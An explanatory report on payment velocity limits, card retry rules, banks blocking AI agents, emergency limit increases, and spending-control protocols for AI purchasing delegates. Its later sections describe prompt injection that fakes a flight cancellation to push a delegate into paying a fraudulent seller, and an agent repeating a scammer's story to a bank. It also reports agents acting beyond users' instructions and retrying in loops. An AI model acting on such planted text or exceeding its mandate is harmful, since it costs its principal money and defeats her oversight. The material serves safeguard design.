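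Published figures for these thresholds differ. PayPal, citing Visa's rules, gives 20 retries in 30 days, but a table on the same page gives 15. *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees*, a notice to merchants from the Canadian bank TD that includes fee changes for 2026, uses 20. The payment processor TabaPay also uses 20, and its software blocks further attempts on its clients' behalf, according to its *Excessive Retry Rules*. The current Visa threshold is therefore 20, and the 15 is probably left over from an older version of the rule.

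Mastercard has two thresholds, 10 retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days. PayPal and TabaPay give both, and TD confirms the first.

| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Retries before fees, if a later attempt might succeed | 20 in 30 days | 10 in 24 hours, 35 in 30 days |
| Retries if the card is stolen or invalid | None | None |
| Fee per excess retry in the US, according to PayPal | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders | $0.50 |

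The companies count attempts slightly differently. TD applies Visa's fee from the 20th failed attempt, whereas PayPal applies it after 20 retries, which would be the 22nd attempt. A merchant who stops after 19 failures avoids the fee on either reading. TabaPay counts Mastercard's 24 hours as a calendar day, so its software could allow ten attempts just before midnight and ten more just after. If Mastercard uses a rolling window, the merchant would owe fees on some of those attempts. TabaPay warns clients that it can't guarantee they will avoid every fee.

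The counter key also determines which attempts count as retries. According to PayPal, Visa compares attempts made with the same credential, so if a merchant tries a token (a number that stands in for the card number) and then the card number itself, Visa doesn't count the second attempt as a retry. TabaPay avoids this gap by counting against a reference that the card number and its tokens share. Mastercard's thresholds apply to attempts for the same amount at the same merchant, so a program that changed the price by a cent each time might never reach them.

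Mastercard also sends merchants advice codes with many declines. Code 03 means the merchant should not try again. Code 01 means new account details are available, usually because the old card has expired. Codes 24 to 30 are used when the customer lacks funds, and each specifies how long to wait before retrying, from one hour to ten days. TD's fee for resubmitting a payment after such advice rose from 5 to 78 Canadian cents in February 2026.

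### Refusals and attempt caps for delegates

An AI delegate needs the same information in a form that its software can act on. A refusal should carry one of three instructions:

| Instruction | Typical reason | What the delegate does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The card is stolen, or the principal has withdrawn permission | Ends the purchase and tells the principal |
| Wait | The delegate has reached a velocity limit, or the issuer is offline | Tries again at a stated time |
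| Correct | The card has expired, or the payment needs the principal's PIN | Gets the missing detail, then tries once more |

Software that enforces a velocity limit can often calculate exactly when a retry would succeed. Suppose the cap is $500 over a rolling 24 hours, and a delegate that has spent $470 tries to make a $40 purchase. If the oldest payment in the window was $25 and drops out at 4:10 p.m., the software can tell the delegate to try again then. Without that information, the delegate might retry every minute all afternoon.

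An exact message would also help a thief learn how much of the allowance is left. The shop could therefore receive only a general code, while the principal's wallet software sends the details to her and to the delegate it has identified.

A "stop" should apply to the purchase as well as the card. Otherwise, a delegate with two cards and instructions to buy a laptop might treat the first refusal as a reason to use the second card. If the issuer refused because the seller looks fraudulent, trying the second card only gives the seller another chance to take the money.

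Even with good instructions, attempts need a separate cap, because a spending limit usually counts only successful payments. Suppose a faulty delegate retries a declined $5 payment once a second for an hour. It makes 3,600 attempts and spends nothing, so a daily spending limit never stops it. The merchant could owe almost $1,800 at Mastercard's US fee, and will probably then block the principal's card, the delegate or both. Khan's catalogue of budget overruns showed that loops like this are a common fault in agent software.

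A principal might allow three attempts at any one purchase and ten refusals a day across all her cards, after which the delegate has to wait for her. A retry at a slightly different price should count as another attempt at the same purchase, and the count should cover every credential the delegate can use. Three attempts are enough to get past a brief outage if the delegate spaces them out, but if it retries immediately, all three will fail during the same outage.

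### Why honest agents resemble card testers

An honest delegate can look much like a card tester. TD tells merchants to watch for repeated requests for the same card at regular intervals, often seconds apart. A delegate may fill in a checkout page in a second or two, and if it buys data, most of its payments will be as small as a card tester's.

Limits on payments per internet address can also block honest purchases. A shopper's purchases normally come from her home or phone, but an AI agent buying for her may run in its supplier's data centre with thousands of others. Suppose a shop accepts at most 20 payments an hour from one address to prevent card testing. If 500 people's agents share an address and each buys one item in the same hour, the shop refuses 480 honest purchases.

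A small amount of such traffic can spoil a good rule. Suppose that delegates now make 5% of the legitimate payments in the earlier example, and that the rule flags 40% of theirs and still flags 1% of the rest. It now flags almost 3% of legitimate payments overall, and false positives rise from 17 to 49 per fraud caught, even though the thieves are behaving as before.

The share of refusals is still a useful signal, because issuers refuse most test payments and should approve most payments from a delegate with a working card. But if a delegate keeps retrying a refused payment, its share of refusals also rises and no longer distinguishes its payments from test payments. Its supplier therefore has a selfish reason to cap attempts.

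### Banks that blocked agents in late 2026

In October 2026 several large banks stopped trying to sort good agents from bad ones and began blocking all outside agents. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them. He called such access too risky for customers and the bank, and said "You don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Meta had launched a personal agent called Muse the month before, with financial features as a central part of the launch.

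Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told customers on 27 October that it would block personal AI agents from online banking because of concerns about fraud and harm to consumers, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). An internal memo warned that agents might act beyond what customers expected and expose the bank to legal liability, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026). BMO, another Canadian bank, also said it doesn't let agents use its online services or carry out transactions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). TD made a similar announcement on 4 November, according to Forster's *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (2026).

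These bans concern logins. An agent can pay with a card number without logging in to the bank account, but JPMorgan also blocked agents from shopping with card numbers that its customers had given them. Agents could already pay with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

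The best argument for blocking logins is that a login lets an agent do nearly everything the customer can. The agent can move savings and, at banks that let customers change their own limits online, may be able to raise the cap meant to restrain it. The bank also can't apply a separate limit to an agent it can't distinguish from the customer. One bank executive told Mills that the executive's bank struggles to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that broke in.

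Banks have less evidence that customers' own agents are doing harm. Mills's sources said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but a spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Hong mentions a report from the Cloud Security Alliance about three AI agents that allegedly helped criminals breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records. The case is a good reason to protect card data, but the behaviour of agents working for thieves is weak evidence of what a customer's shopping assistant would do with her account.

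The base-rate argument against blocking also applies to agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 logins by agents would cause a serious loss, and that each honest customer the bank turns away loses $1 worth of convenience. Blocking every agent then costs $999 for each harmful login it prevents. That is worthwhile if the agent could empty a $20,000 account, but not if the agent has only a card capped at $500 per rolling 24 hours and the principal checks it daily, because the most she could lose is $500.

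So the case for blocking is much stronger for logins than for capped cards. The case for JPMorgan's ban on shared card numbers falls somewhere between the two. An ordinary card number has no separate cap for the agent, and anyone who steals it from the agent can use it. A coalition of global banks had warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

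Blocking may also push customers toward methods that are even harder for the bank to detect. For example, an agent running in the customer's own browser on her laptop doesn't connect from a data-centre address. RBC acknowledged that its ban might disappoint a small portion of clients, and several bank executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

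Most banks allow read-only access or are moving toward it, according to Mills. The agent can then see balances and transactions but can't move money. JPMorgan supports this kind of sharing through open banking, in which customers authorise an intermediary to pass on their data without handing over their passwords. Since August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital has also let its customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong notes that the customer has to approve each trade, and that the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

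Stripe offers agents a virtual card that works for only one purchase, so a thief can't use the number if they steal it afterwards. But merchants told the Journal that the card networks class it as a commercial card, which costs more to accept.

### Identifying legitimate agents

If a bank could recognise legitimate agents, it could admit them and block others. To do this, the bank or shop checks the agent's identity and its mandate. The industry calls this "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make when someone opens an account.

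Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, are developing a standard for this called Poppy, or Personal Agent Protocol. Sierra says it covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company, whether the task is buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. Meta brought up Poppy when Hong asked what would happen to Muse if more banks blocked agents. Meta makes Muse, so it has an interest in a standard that would let Muse back in. Banks will have to decide whether they trust the identities Poppy provides.

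Reliably labeling delegates' payments would fix many of the problems that agents cause for fraud rules. The shop could count those payments by principal instead of by internet address, so the 500 delegates that share an address would each have a count of one. The issuer could go back to flagging 1% of people's payments and write a separate rule for delegates, based on how delegates normally behave.

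The label has to be hard to obtain, though, or thieves will register their own agents. It also doesn't guarantee that a purchase is correct, since an agent with a genuine identity and a valid permission can still order the wrong thing 40 times, or a seller can trick it into paying twice. But if the issuer counts each agent's payments separately, it can refuse one agent's next payment and leave the principal's own card working.

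## Urgent payments and temporary changes to limits

A refused payment is usually a nuisance, but some payments can't wait. Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight home at 11 p.m. She needs a new ticket for $600 and a hotel room for $200, but her card has a limit of $500 a day. She phones the issuer and asks it to lift the limit at once. A thief who has her card and knows a little about her can phone with the same story.

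Fraudsters use urgency because people in a hurry check less. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025), a report on Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, describes scams that use pressure and a sense of urgency to get people to pay. If issuers lifted limits for anyone who claimed an emergency, thieves would claim emergencies to get around the limits.

Issuers and banks have four main responses, which they can also combine:

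| Response | Who decides | Time | Fraud it stops | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check that releases the payment | The issuer, once the customer passes | Seconds or minutes | Thieves who can't pass the check | Customers who have lost their phone or forgotten their PIN |
| Temporary increase with an expiry | The issuer or the customer | Minutes | Large losses after the increase ends | Customers whose thief obtains the increase |
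| Waiting period before an increase | A fixed rule, and sometimes the bank | 24 to 48 hours | Robbery and brief account break-ins | Anyone with a real emergency |
| Hold on the payment | The bank or a fixed rule | A day to several days | Scams in which the victim sends the money | Customers with a deadline, such as home buyers |

### Identity checks and temporary increases

An identity check is the quickest way to help the traveller. She confirms the payment with her fingerprint in the issuer's app and has her ticket a minute later. A thief who has only the card fails the check. But a traveller whose phone was stolen along with her bag also fails it, and that theft may be why she is stranded.

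The identity check also doesn't protect a customer whom a scammer has deceived. In what the UK calls authorised push payment fraud, the victim sends the money herself, for example to a fake landlord. She has the right phone and fingerprint and wants the payment to go through, so she can pass the check every time she pays. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening, according to the banking trade body UK Finance.

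A temporary increase limits the damage if the issuer believes the wrong person. Suppose the issuer raises the traveller's limit from $500 to $1,500 until noon the next day. If the limit uses a rolling 24-hour window and the caller was a thief, the increase costs at most another $1,000. A thief who spent for three days before anyone noticed could take $4,500 if the increase were permanent, compared with $2,500 if it were temporary. The customer could lower a permanent limit herself after the trip, but the UK's experience with contactless limits suggests that few people change such settings.

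The expiry of a temporary limit can also cause problems. If the traveller spends $800 at 11 p.m. and her limit returns to $500 at noon the next day, her rolling 24-hour total is still $800, so the software declines every payment until 11 p.m. The issuer can avoid this by counting the emergency payments separately. Better still, it could approve one payment of up to $600 to the airline and one of up to $200 to the hotel, so that a thief who obtained the approval could use it for a flight and a room but not for gift cards.

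Customers control the limit on instant bank transfers in euros. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks to let customers who ask for it set a maximum per day or per payment. Customers must also be able to change the maximum at any time before they place a payment order, according to *New Regulation on Instant Credit Transfers* by the Luxembourg law firm Elvinger Hoss. Holvi, which provides business accounts, doesn't send an over-limit payment as an instant transfer. It notifies the customer and offers the option of changing the limit, according to its *Set your SEPA Instant Payment limits*.

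This suits the stranded traveller, who can raise the limit, pay and lower it again. It also catches some mistakes, such as typing €5,000 instead of €500. But it offers little protection against a scammer who is on the phone telling the customer what to press, because she can raise the limit just as easily to pay him.

### Brazil's waiting periods

Brazil delays increases to Pix limits because criminals have used Pix to move victims' money during robberies and kidnappings. The central bank said it wanted to prevent an immediate increase while the customer is in danger, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Banco Central divulga limite de movimentação no Pix*. An identity check does not help in such cases, because the robber can force the victim to pass it.

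The main rules are in Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB Nº 142, de 23 de setembro de 2021* (2021), which is still in force. From 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., a customer can send other individuals up to 1,000 reais in total by Pix. She can ask for a higher limit, but an increase requested online or in the app takes at least 24 hours. So a robber who takes her unlocked phone at 10 p.m. can send 1,000 reais to an accomplice, but to send more he has to keep control of the account at least until morning.

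Customers can prepare for emergencies by registering accounts that may receive more than the cap. For example, a woman who might need to send her brother money at night can register his account in advance. Online registration also takes at least 24 hours, so that a robber can't register an accomplice's account and immediately transfer more than the cap to it.

A waiting period must cover every change with the same effect as raising the limit. The resolution also applies the night cap to payments customers schedule in the evening for the early hours. Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB Nº 331, de 1 de dezembro de 2022* (2022) allowed banks to let customers start the night period at 10 p.m. instead of 8 p.m., but the change took 24 to 48 hours to take effect. Without that delay, a robber at 9 p.m. could have changed the setting and used the daytime limit until 10.

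Even after the wait, the bank could refuse the increase. A later instruction has replaced the one from 2022, but Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (2026), an amendment that took effect in October 2026, still leaves increases to the bank's discretion.

Brazil also limits payments from new devices. Since November 2024, a customer using a phone or computer that she hasn't registered with her bank can send at most R$200 per payment and R$1,000 a day. This limits how much a criminal can steal if he has her password but not her phone. According to Sindcont-SP, an accountants' union in São Paulo, the central bank applied the rule only to devices that had never made a Pix payment, to avoid inconveniencing existing customers.

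In 2025, 21% of all Pix payments between individuals and 8% of those from individuals to businesses were above R$200. If people with new phones pay similar amounts, most of their payments would go through even before they register the phone.

### Holds in Singapore and the UK

A waiting period for raising a limit doesn't help if the customer's limit already covers the fraudulent payment. Banks can instead accept the payment order and delay sending the money, which gives the customer time to change her mind.

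Since 15 October 2025, seven large banks in Singapore have automatically checked payments from personal accounts with at least S$50,000. If a payment would bring withdrawals over the past 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank holds that payment and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*. This is a velocity limit with a rolling window and a cap that depends on the balance. If a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$15,000 in the afternoon, the bank holds or rejects the afternoon payment.

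When a bank holds a payment, it notifies the customer and releases the payment automatically after 24 hours unless she cancels it. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) lists exemptions for standing instructions and for bills from organisations the bank recognises. Customers can't approve other recipients in advance, and even a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank may be held, because her bank can't see who owns that account. OCBC, one of the seven banks, says on its *Shared Responsibility Framework* page that customers can't opt out.

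Fintech News Singapore reports that customers can verify an urgent payment at a branch, at a cash machine or through the bank's contact centre. A second article from the same publication says regulators want a "cognitive break" to interrupt a scammer's pressure, though the rule drew complaints on forums such as Reddit. A branch visit helps interrupt that pressure because staff may ask what the payment is for.

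A patient scammer could still get around the rule by persuading the customer with S$80,000 to send exactly half. By the next day her balance is S$40,000, below the S$50,000 threshold, so the rule no longer protects the rest. The banks also apply the 50% test to each account separately, so a customer with two such accounts could lose half of each on the same day. Other fraud checks might catch these payments. The S$50,000 threshold is in line with guidelines from Singapore's regulators, and the association says a lower one could cause too many false alarms.

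In the UK, the bank decides whether to delay a payment. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to do so until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, so an order received on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. The bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must do so by the end of the next business day after it receives the order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because even people with steady habits sometimes make one.

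The bank may use the delay only to find out whether it should make the payment, by contacting the payer or others such as the police. Once it has established that it should, it must send the money without waiting for the deadline. When it contacts the customer, it can also try to talk them out of paying. Firms told the FCA that if they simply refused a payment, a victim who trusted the fraudster might pay through another bank. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* recounts that when the government announced the law, a Treasury minister said the extra time would help banks reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell".

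If the suspicion is wrong, the bank must cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, but not wider losses. For example, it must reimburse a customer for a £12 late fee on her credit card, but not for missing a good investment. The power also doesn't cover card payments that start with the merchant's request, so a bank can't use it to pause an ordinary online purchase.

Brazil also lets the bank that receives a suspicious Pix transfer block the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates, then return it or release it. This can work even if the sender hasn't realised that anything is wrong, but only if the receiving bank acts before the fraudster moves the money on.

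### What the evidence shows

There is little published evidence on how well any of these measures work. There appear to be no figures on how much fraud Singapore's holds have stopped or how many legitimate payments they have delayed. The Brazilian central bank's 2025 report on Pix describes the country's device caps but doesn't estimate their effect. There also appear to be no estimates for the EU's customer-set limits.

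The best data come from the UK, but they don't isolate the effect of delays. In its *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), the consultancy Frontier Economics compared authorised push payment fraud in April to December 2023 with October 2024 to June 2025 and found that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. It attributed the fall mainly to a rule that made banks refund most victims. Banks with the highest fraud rates before the rule had the largest reductions, as one would expect if the cost of refunds pushed them to act.

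The refund rule and the power to delay payments both took effect in October 2024, but Frontier did not assess the power to delay. Some of the 21% may be due to delays, since the refund rule gave banks a reason to use them. The comparison included only scams that victims reported within six months, so it provides the least evidence about long romance and investment scams, where a conversation during a hold might help most.

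Some fraud may have moved to payments abroad. Annual losses from scams involving those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The refund rule doesn't cover them, and the power to delay covers only sterling payments within the UK.

The harm to honest customers is even harder to measure. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the technical report behind the presentation, says banks did not provide comparable data on how often they held payments or how many of the held payments were legitimate. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever. Another said it held more payments at first but later resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. Firms worried most about business customers, because a hold can disrupt payroll, supply chains or a property purchase.

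### Lowering limits quickly and raising them slowly

Brazil's 2022 instruction required banks to lower an individual's limit immediately on request. They could refuse a request for a higher limit, and an approved increase took 24 to 48 hours.

Wrongly raising a customer's limit may cost her money she can't recover, while wrongly lowering it only blocks some payments until she corrects it. A customer who discovers at midnight that her phone is missing needs to cut the limit to zero at once, and every extra question she has to answer first gives the thief more time.

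Reducing a limit can also cause harm. If an employee wrongly lowers a company's limit on payday, the staff may go unpaid. Brazil's instruction gave banks up to one business day to carry out a company's request for a reduction, which left some time to check it.

Slow increases can also discourage people from lowering their limits. A customer who cuts her limit before a night out and has to wait a day to restore it may not bother to cut it next time. Scheduling the change in advance solves this. Brazil's night cap ends at 6 a.m. without a request, so a robber gains nothing by asking. A principal could give her delegate a cap of $500 during the day and $100 while she sleeps.

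The delay before a higher limit takes effect should depend on how long an attacker can keep up the pressure. A robber would find it hard to hold someone for a day, but a romance scammer who has spent months winning a victim's trust can easily wait another day. Stronger proof or a conversation with someone else is more useful against the scammer than a delay alone.

A principal could let her AI delegate lower its own limits at any time. If an attacker tricks the delegate into cutting its cap to zero, the work stops until she restores it, which is annoying but does little harm. Increases should need her approval, and large permanent ones should also take effect only after a delay. The same rule should cover adding a card, resetting a counter, or giving a new sub-agent its own budget, since each lets the delegate spend more.

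### A cancelled flight at 1 a.m.

Suppose an airline cancels a principal's morning flight at 1 a.m. while she is asleep. Her delegate finds one seat that would still get her to a client meeting, but it costs $900 and the delegate has a cap of $500 per rolling 24 hours. The delegate should first ask the airline for a free replacement, which airlines often offer after a cancellation. Suppose none is available.

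Assume that there is a 50% chance that someone else buys the seat before she wakes at 7, and that missing the meeting would cost her $2,000. If she misses it, she at least saves the $900 fare, so:

Average cost of waiting = 50% × ($2,000 − $900) = $550

But if the cancellation is a trick and the seller is a fraud, buying the ticket loses $900. The main options compare as follows:

| Response | Who decides at 1 a.m. | If the emergency is real | Most she can lose if it is fake |
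|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The payment software | She loses $550 on average | Nothing |
| Reserve of $1,000 | The payment software, under rules she set earlier | She gets the seat within minutes | $1,000 |
| Second approver | A person she chose earlier | She gets the seat if that person answers in time | $900 |
| Refundable ticket | Whoever can release the money | She gets the seat, probably at a higher price | The full price, if the seller is a fraud |

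After a refusal, the software could ring her phone instead of waiting until 7. Many people would rather lose some sleep than miss a meeting. The other options matter when her phone is off or she doesn't hear it.

A reserve fund is money the delegate can use only in an emergency the principal has defined in advance. She might set aside $1,000 for replacement travel, to be spent only after the software has confirmed with the original airline that the flight was cancelled. The reserve needs its own counter, so that a $900 ticket leaves the ordinary $500 daily allowance for a taxi and a meal. It shouldn't refill until she has reviewed what the delegate bought. Over a ten-day trip, the delegate could then lose at most $6,000, from ten daily allowances and one reserve. Raising the daily cap to $1,500 would also cover the flight, but it would raise the possible loss to $15,000.

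The reserve could be limited to airlines that the principal has approved. Brazil allows this kind of exception for recipients that customers register as trusted, but Singapore forbids it for large outflows, presumably because a scammer could persuade a victim to register him. The danger is smaller here if the principal chooses well-known airlines before any trip goes wrong and the delegate can't add to the list. A 24-hour wait before new names take effect would also help.

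A second approver can deal with emergencies that the principal didn't foresee. At 1 a.m. in New York in winter it is 2 p.m. in Singapore, so a colleague there could review the request within minutes. The approval should cover one ticket from one seller for up to $900 and expire after an hour. The principal should also cap how much the colleague can release in a month, in case someone takes over the colleague's account.

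The colleague may know less than the principal about whether the trip is worth $900, and may approve the request without reading it carefully. The request should therefore include something the colleague can check, such as the flight number, and the colleague should look it up on the airline's own website.

A refundable ticket limits the loss from an honest mistake, because the principal can cancel it when she wakes. But a refundable fare of $1,100 would still exceed both the $500 cap and the $1,000 reserve, so the delegate would need a larger reserve or the colleague's approval for the higher price. A fraudulent seller can also promise a refund and never pay it.

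Some airlines will hold a fare for a small fee. If the delegate can hold it until 8 a.m. for $30, it can pay the fee within its ordinary cap and the principal can decide in the morning. That is better than any option in the table, so the delegate should look for a hold before it asks for more money.

### Why the delegate's claim of urgency isn't enough

A capable delegate may well recognise a real emergency, but letting it raise its own limit whenever it judges a purchase urgent is risky. Its judgement depends on what it reads, and other people write much of that. A dishonest seller can falsely claim that only one seat is left. An attacker can plant text in an email or on a web page to make the delegate treat it as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. The attacker might use this text to report a cancellation that never happened and link to a fake booking site.

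If an urgent message could raise the limit, anyone able to get such a message to the delegate could raise it too. A delegate that is neither malicious nor careless may still report that the flight is cancelled and the seat is about to sell when neither is true. Agents are already fairly easy to mislead about payments, as the *Agent Money Benchmark* found when dishonest sellers asked them to pay twice for the same data.

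In the flight example, buying the ticket saves $550 on average if the emergency is real and loses $900 if it is fake, so buying is worthwhile only if at least 62% of such emergencies are real ($900 divided by $1,450). Suppose a company's delegates receive 100 real cancellation notices and 100 fake ones in a year, and believe them all. Only half are real, so the company would do better to refuse every purchase. If the payment software checks each notice with the airline and catches 95 of the fakes, about 95% of the remaining notices are real, which is well above the 62% needed to make buying worthwhile.

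The check has to use information that the attacker couldn't have supplied. The software should use the booking reference it stored when the principal bought the original ticket, and contact the airline at an address it already has. If it instead follows a link in the cancellation email, the attacker's site will confirm the fake cancellation. The principal should also enter the second approver's contact details herself. Otherwise the planted text could include the phone number of an accomplice who poses as a colleague and approves every request.

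A UK bank may delay a suspicious transfer so that it can ask the customer about it. But if an AI agent handles her email and messages, the agent could answer for her and repeat the scammer's story. The bank should ask her through a channel that the agent can't use, such as a phone call or a prompt that needs her fingerprint.

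## Spending limits built for AI agents and how they performed

A delegate can keep buying while the account holder is asleep or not checking her phone, so software has to enforce the delegate's limits without her. Payment companies had some experience with this before AI agents, because customers already let companies and relatives pay from their accounts.

### Delegated payments before AI agents

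UK variable recurring payments let a customer authorise a company once to take payments of different sizes from her bank account. A savings app might use them to move whatever she can spare each week. Under the UK's Open Banking Standard, her consent sets a maximum for each payment and a maximum total for a period of anywhere from a day to a year, and her bank enforces both limits. The period can start on the date of her consent or follow the calendar.

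If a customer allows £200 per payment and £500 a month, a faulty app could take the full £500 within a minute, in two payments of £200 and one of £100. The bank would then refuse further payments until the next month. If the limit resets at the start of each calendar month, the app could take £1,000 in two days, with £500 on the last day of one month and £500 on the first day of the next.

UPI Circle applies a similar idea to people. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs India's instant-payment system, UPI, launched UPI Circle in August 2024. An account holder can let someone else, such as an elderly parent or a household employee, pay from her account. Under partial delegation, she approves each payment herself. Under full delegation, the other person can pay without asking, but the launch rules cap each payment at 5,000 rupees and the monthly total at 15,000 rupees.

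A dishonest employee could use up the month's allowance within a few minutes by making three payments of 5,000 rupees. The monthly cap therefore limits the loss but barely slows the spending. An AI delegate is more like this employee than like the savings app, because it usually chooses whom to pay.

### Google's AP2 mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns a mandate into a signed file that other companies' software can check. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group whose members will continue to develop it as a standard.

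Suppose a principal asks her delegate to buy a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Before she leaves, she signs two open mandates, which state the conditions a purchase must meet. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate sets the price range and the cards the delegate may use. When the delegate finds the shoes, it signs closed versions of both mandates for that purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandate, and the credential provider (the firm that supplies the card details, such as a wallet company) checks the payment mandate.

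A payment mandate can limit spending in three ways. An amount range restricts the size of each payment, and a budget caps the total. A recurrence rule sets how often the delegate may reuse the mandate and can also cap the number of payments.

The recurrence rule is a narrow velocity limit. Each payment has to be far enough from the previous one to fit the stated frequency, so a daily mandate allows one payment a day, not several payments up to a daily total. A mandate for monthly payments of up to $50, with a maximum of 12, limits the loss to $50 a month and $600 overall. The rule suits a subscription but not an agent that buys office supplies, because under a daily mandate the second order of the day would fail even if it cost $3.

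For the office delegate, the principal could choose the "on demand" frequency, which requires no gap between payments, and rely on the budget. But a budget caps only the total, so the delegate could spend all of a $500 budget in a minute. To limit spending to $500 a day, the principal could sign a new $500 mandate every morning that expires that night. AP2 also lets developers define new kinds of constraint, so they could add a rolling daily total.

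Short expiry times limit the damage from a forgotten mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the delegate time to finish the task. Its sample mandate, for a pair of gold sneakers, lasts one hour.

A signed file doesn't change when the delegate uses it, so the credential provider has to record earlier payments. If a mandate allowed cards from two providers that didn't share their records, each might let the delegate spend the whole budget. AP2 also forbids a delegate from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But AP2 treats an AI agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore that rule, so the provider should still track used mandates.

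Under AP2, if a payment breaks a constraint, the provider withholds the payment credential and returns a receipt with an error. The shop or the provider can also ask the principal to approve the specific purchase. AP2 doesn't yet cover delegates that pass a mandate to a sub-agent, so developers must work out how to divide a budget.

### Payment tokens from Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

Stripe's Shared Payment Token lets an agent pay a seller without revealing the card number. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates the token for one seller and sets the currency, maximum amount and expiry. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* has a maximum of $10 and expires after 24 hours. Stripe records how much the seller has collected and deactivates the token when it reaches the maximum. The billing company Lago says Stripe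 then rejects further payments, which Lago handles like any other failed payment.

This maximum mainly protects the buyer from the seller. The agent sets it to match the price of the purchase, so a seller who agreed to charge $10 can't charge $100. It does little to restrain the agent, which can create another token for its next purchase. An agent could spend $500 with fifty $10 tokens without exceeding the limit on any of them.

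Stripe appears to be working on a limit that renews. Stripe's *Class* reference page for an alpha version of its Ruby library lists an interval at which the token's allowance resets, but the *Class* page for the beta version doesn't. *Support for agentic commerce tokens*, a notice from the billing company Orb, mentions both one-time and recurring limits. A token that allowed $20 a month would have a velocity limit, but only for one seller. The principal would still need a shared counter for all of her delegate's tokens.

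Visa and Mastercard each announced tokens for AI agents in April 2025. These tokens replace the card number and link each payment to a particular agent. Visa said cardholders would also be able to set spending limits and conditions. A spending limit could apply to each purchase separately, in which case it wouldn't be a velocity limit.

The link to the agent may be the more useful feature for velocity limits, because it lets the issuer count the agent's payments separately. Stripe has extended its tokens to work with Visa's and Mastercard's, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, so one purchase may have to satisfy several companies' limits.

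| | AP2 payment mandate | Stripe token | Visa and Mastercard agent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one payment | Yes, with an amount range | Only through the cap on the total | Depends on the cardholder's and issuer's settings |
| Cap on a total | Yes, with a budget | Yes | Depends on the settings |
| Cap on the number of payments | Yes, with a recurrence rule | None in the sample token | Depends on the settings |
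| Velocity limit | One payment per period | None in the sample token; recurring limits in preview | Only if the issuer or network adds one |
| Who enforces it | The credential provider and, where involved, the network | Stripe | The issuer or network |
| At the limit | Refusal, or a request for the principal's approval | Stripe rejects the payment | The issuer or network declines the payment |

### The eight checks in AESP

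Wang's AESP combines a per-transaction limit with budgets for three different periods. Before it signs a payment, the software makes eight checks in a fixed order. The figures in brackets come from Wang's sample policy, with its currency units read as dollars:

1. The amount is within the per-transaction limit ($100).
2. The time is within the permitted hours (9 a.m. to 9 p.m.).
3. The recipient is on the approved list (10 addresses).
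4. The payment uses an approved blockchain (3 choices).
5. The payment uses an approved method (4 choices).
6. The delegate has already made a successful payment under this policy.
7. The payment leaves a minimum balance in the account ($10).
8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets ($500, $2,000 and $5,000).

The eighth check counts outstanding reservations as well as completed payments. If the payment fits within all three budgets, the software reserves the amount in each of them in the same step. Because this check comes last, the software rejects a payment to an unapproved recipient before reserving any of the budget.

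Suppose the delegate has spent $450 in the last 24 hours and tries to pay an approved supplier $80 at 2 p.m. The payment passes the first seven checks but would bring the daily total to $530. AESP sends it to the principal, who can approve, reject or change it. By default, the request expires if she doesn't answer within 30 minutes.

The budgets also restrict one another. A delegate that spends $500 a day reaches the weekly limit after four days and has to wait until the first day's spending is a week old. Wang defines the monthly limit by calendar month in the table of settings, but describes all three budgets as rolling in the explanation of the eighth check. A rolling 30-day limit would hold a faulty delegate to $5,000 in any 30 days, but with a calendar-month limit the delegate could spend $9,000 in 30 days if the budget restarted about halfway through.

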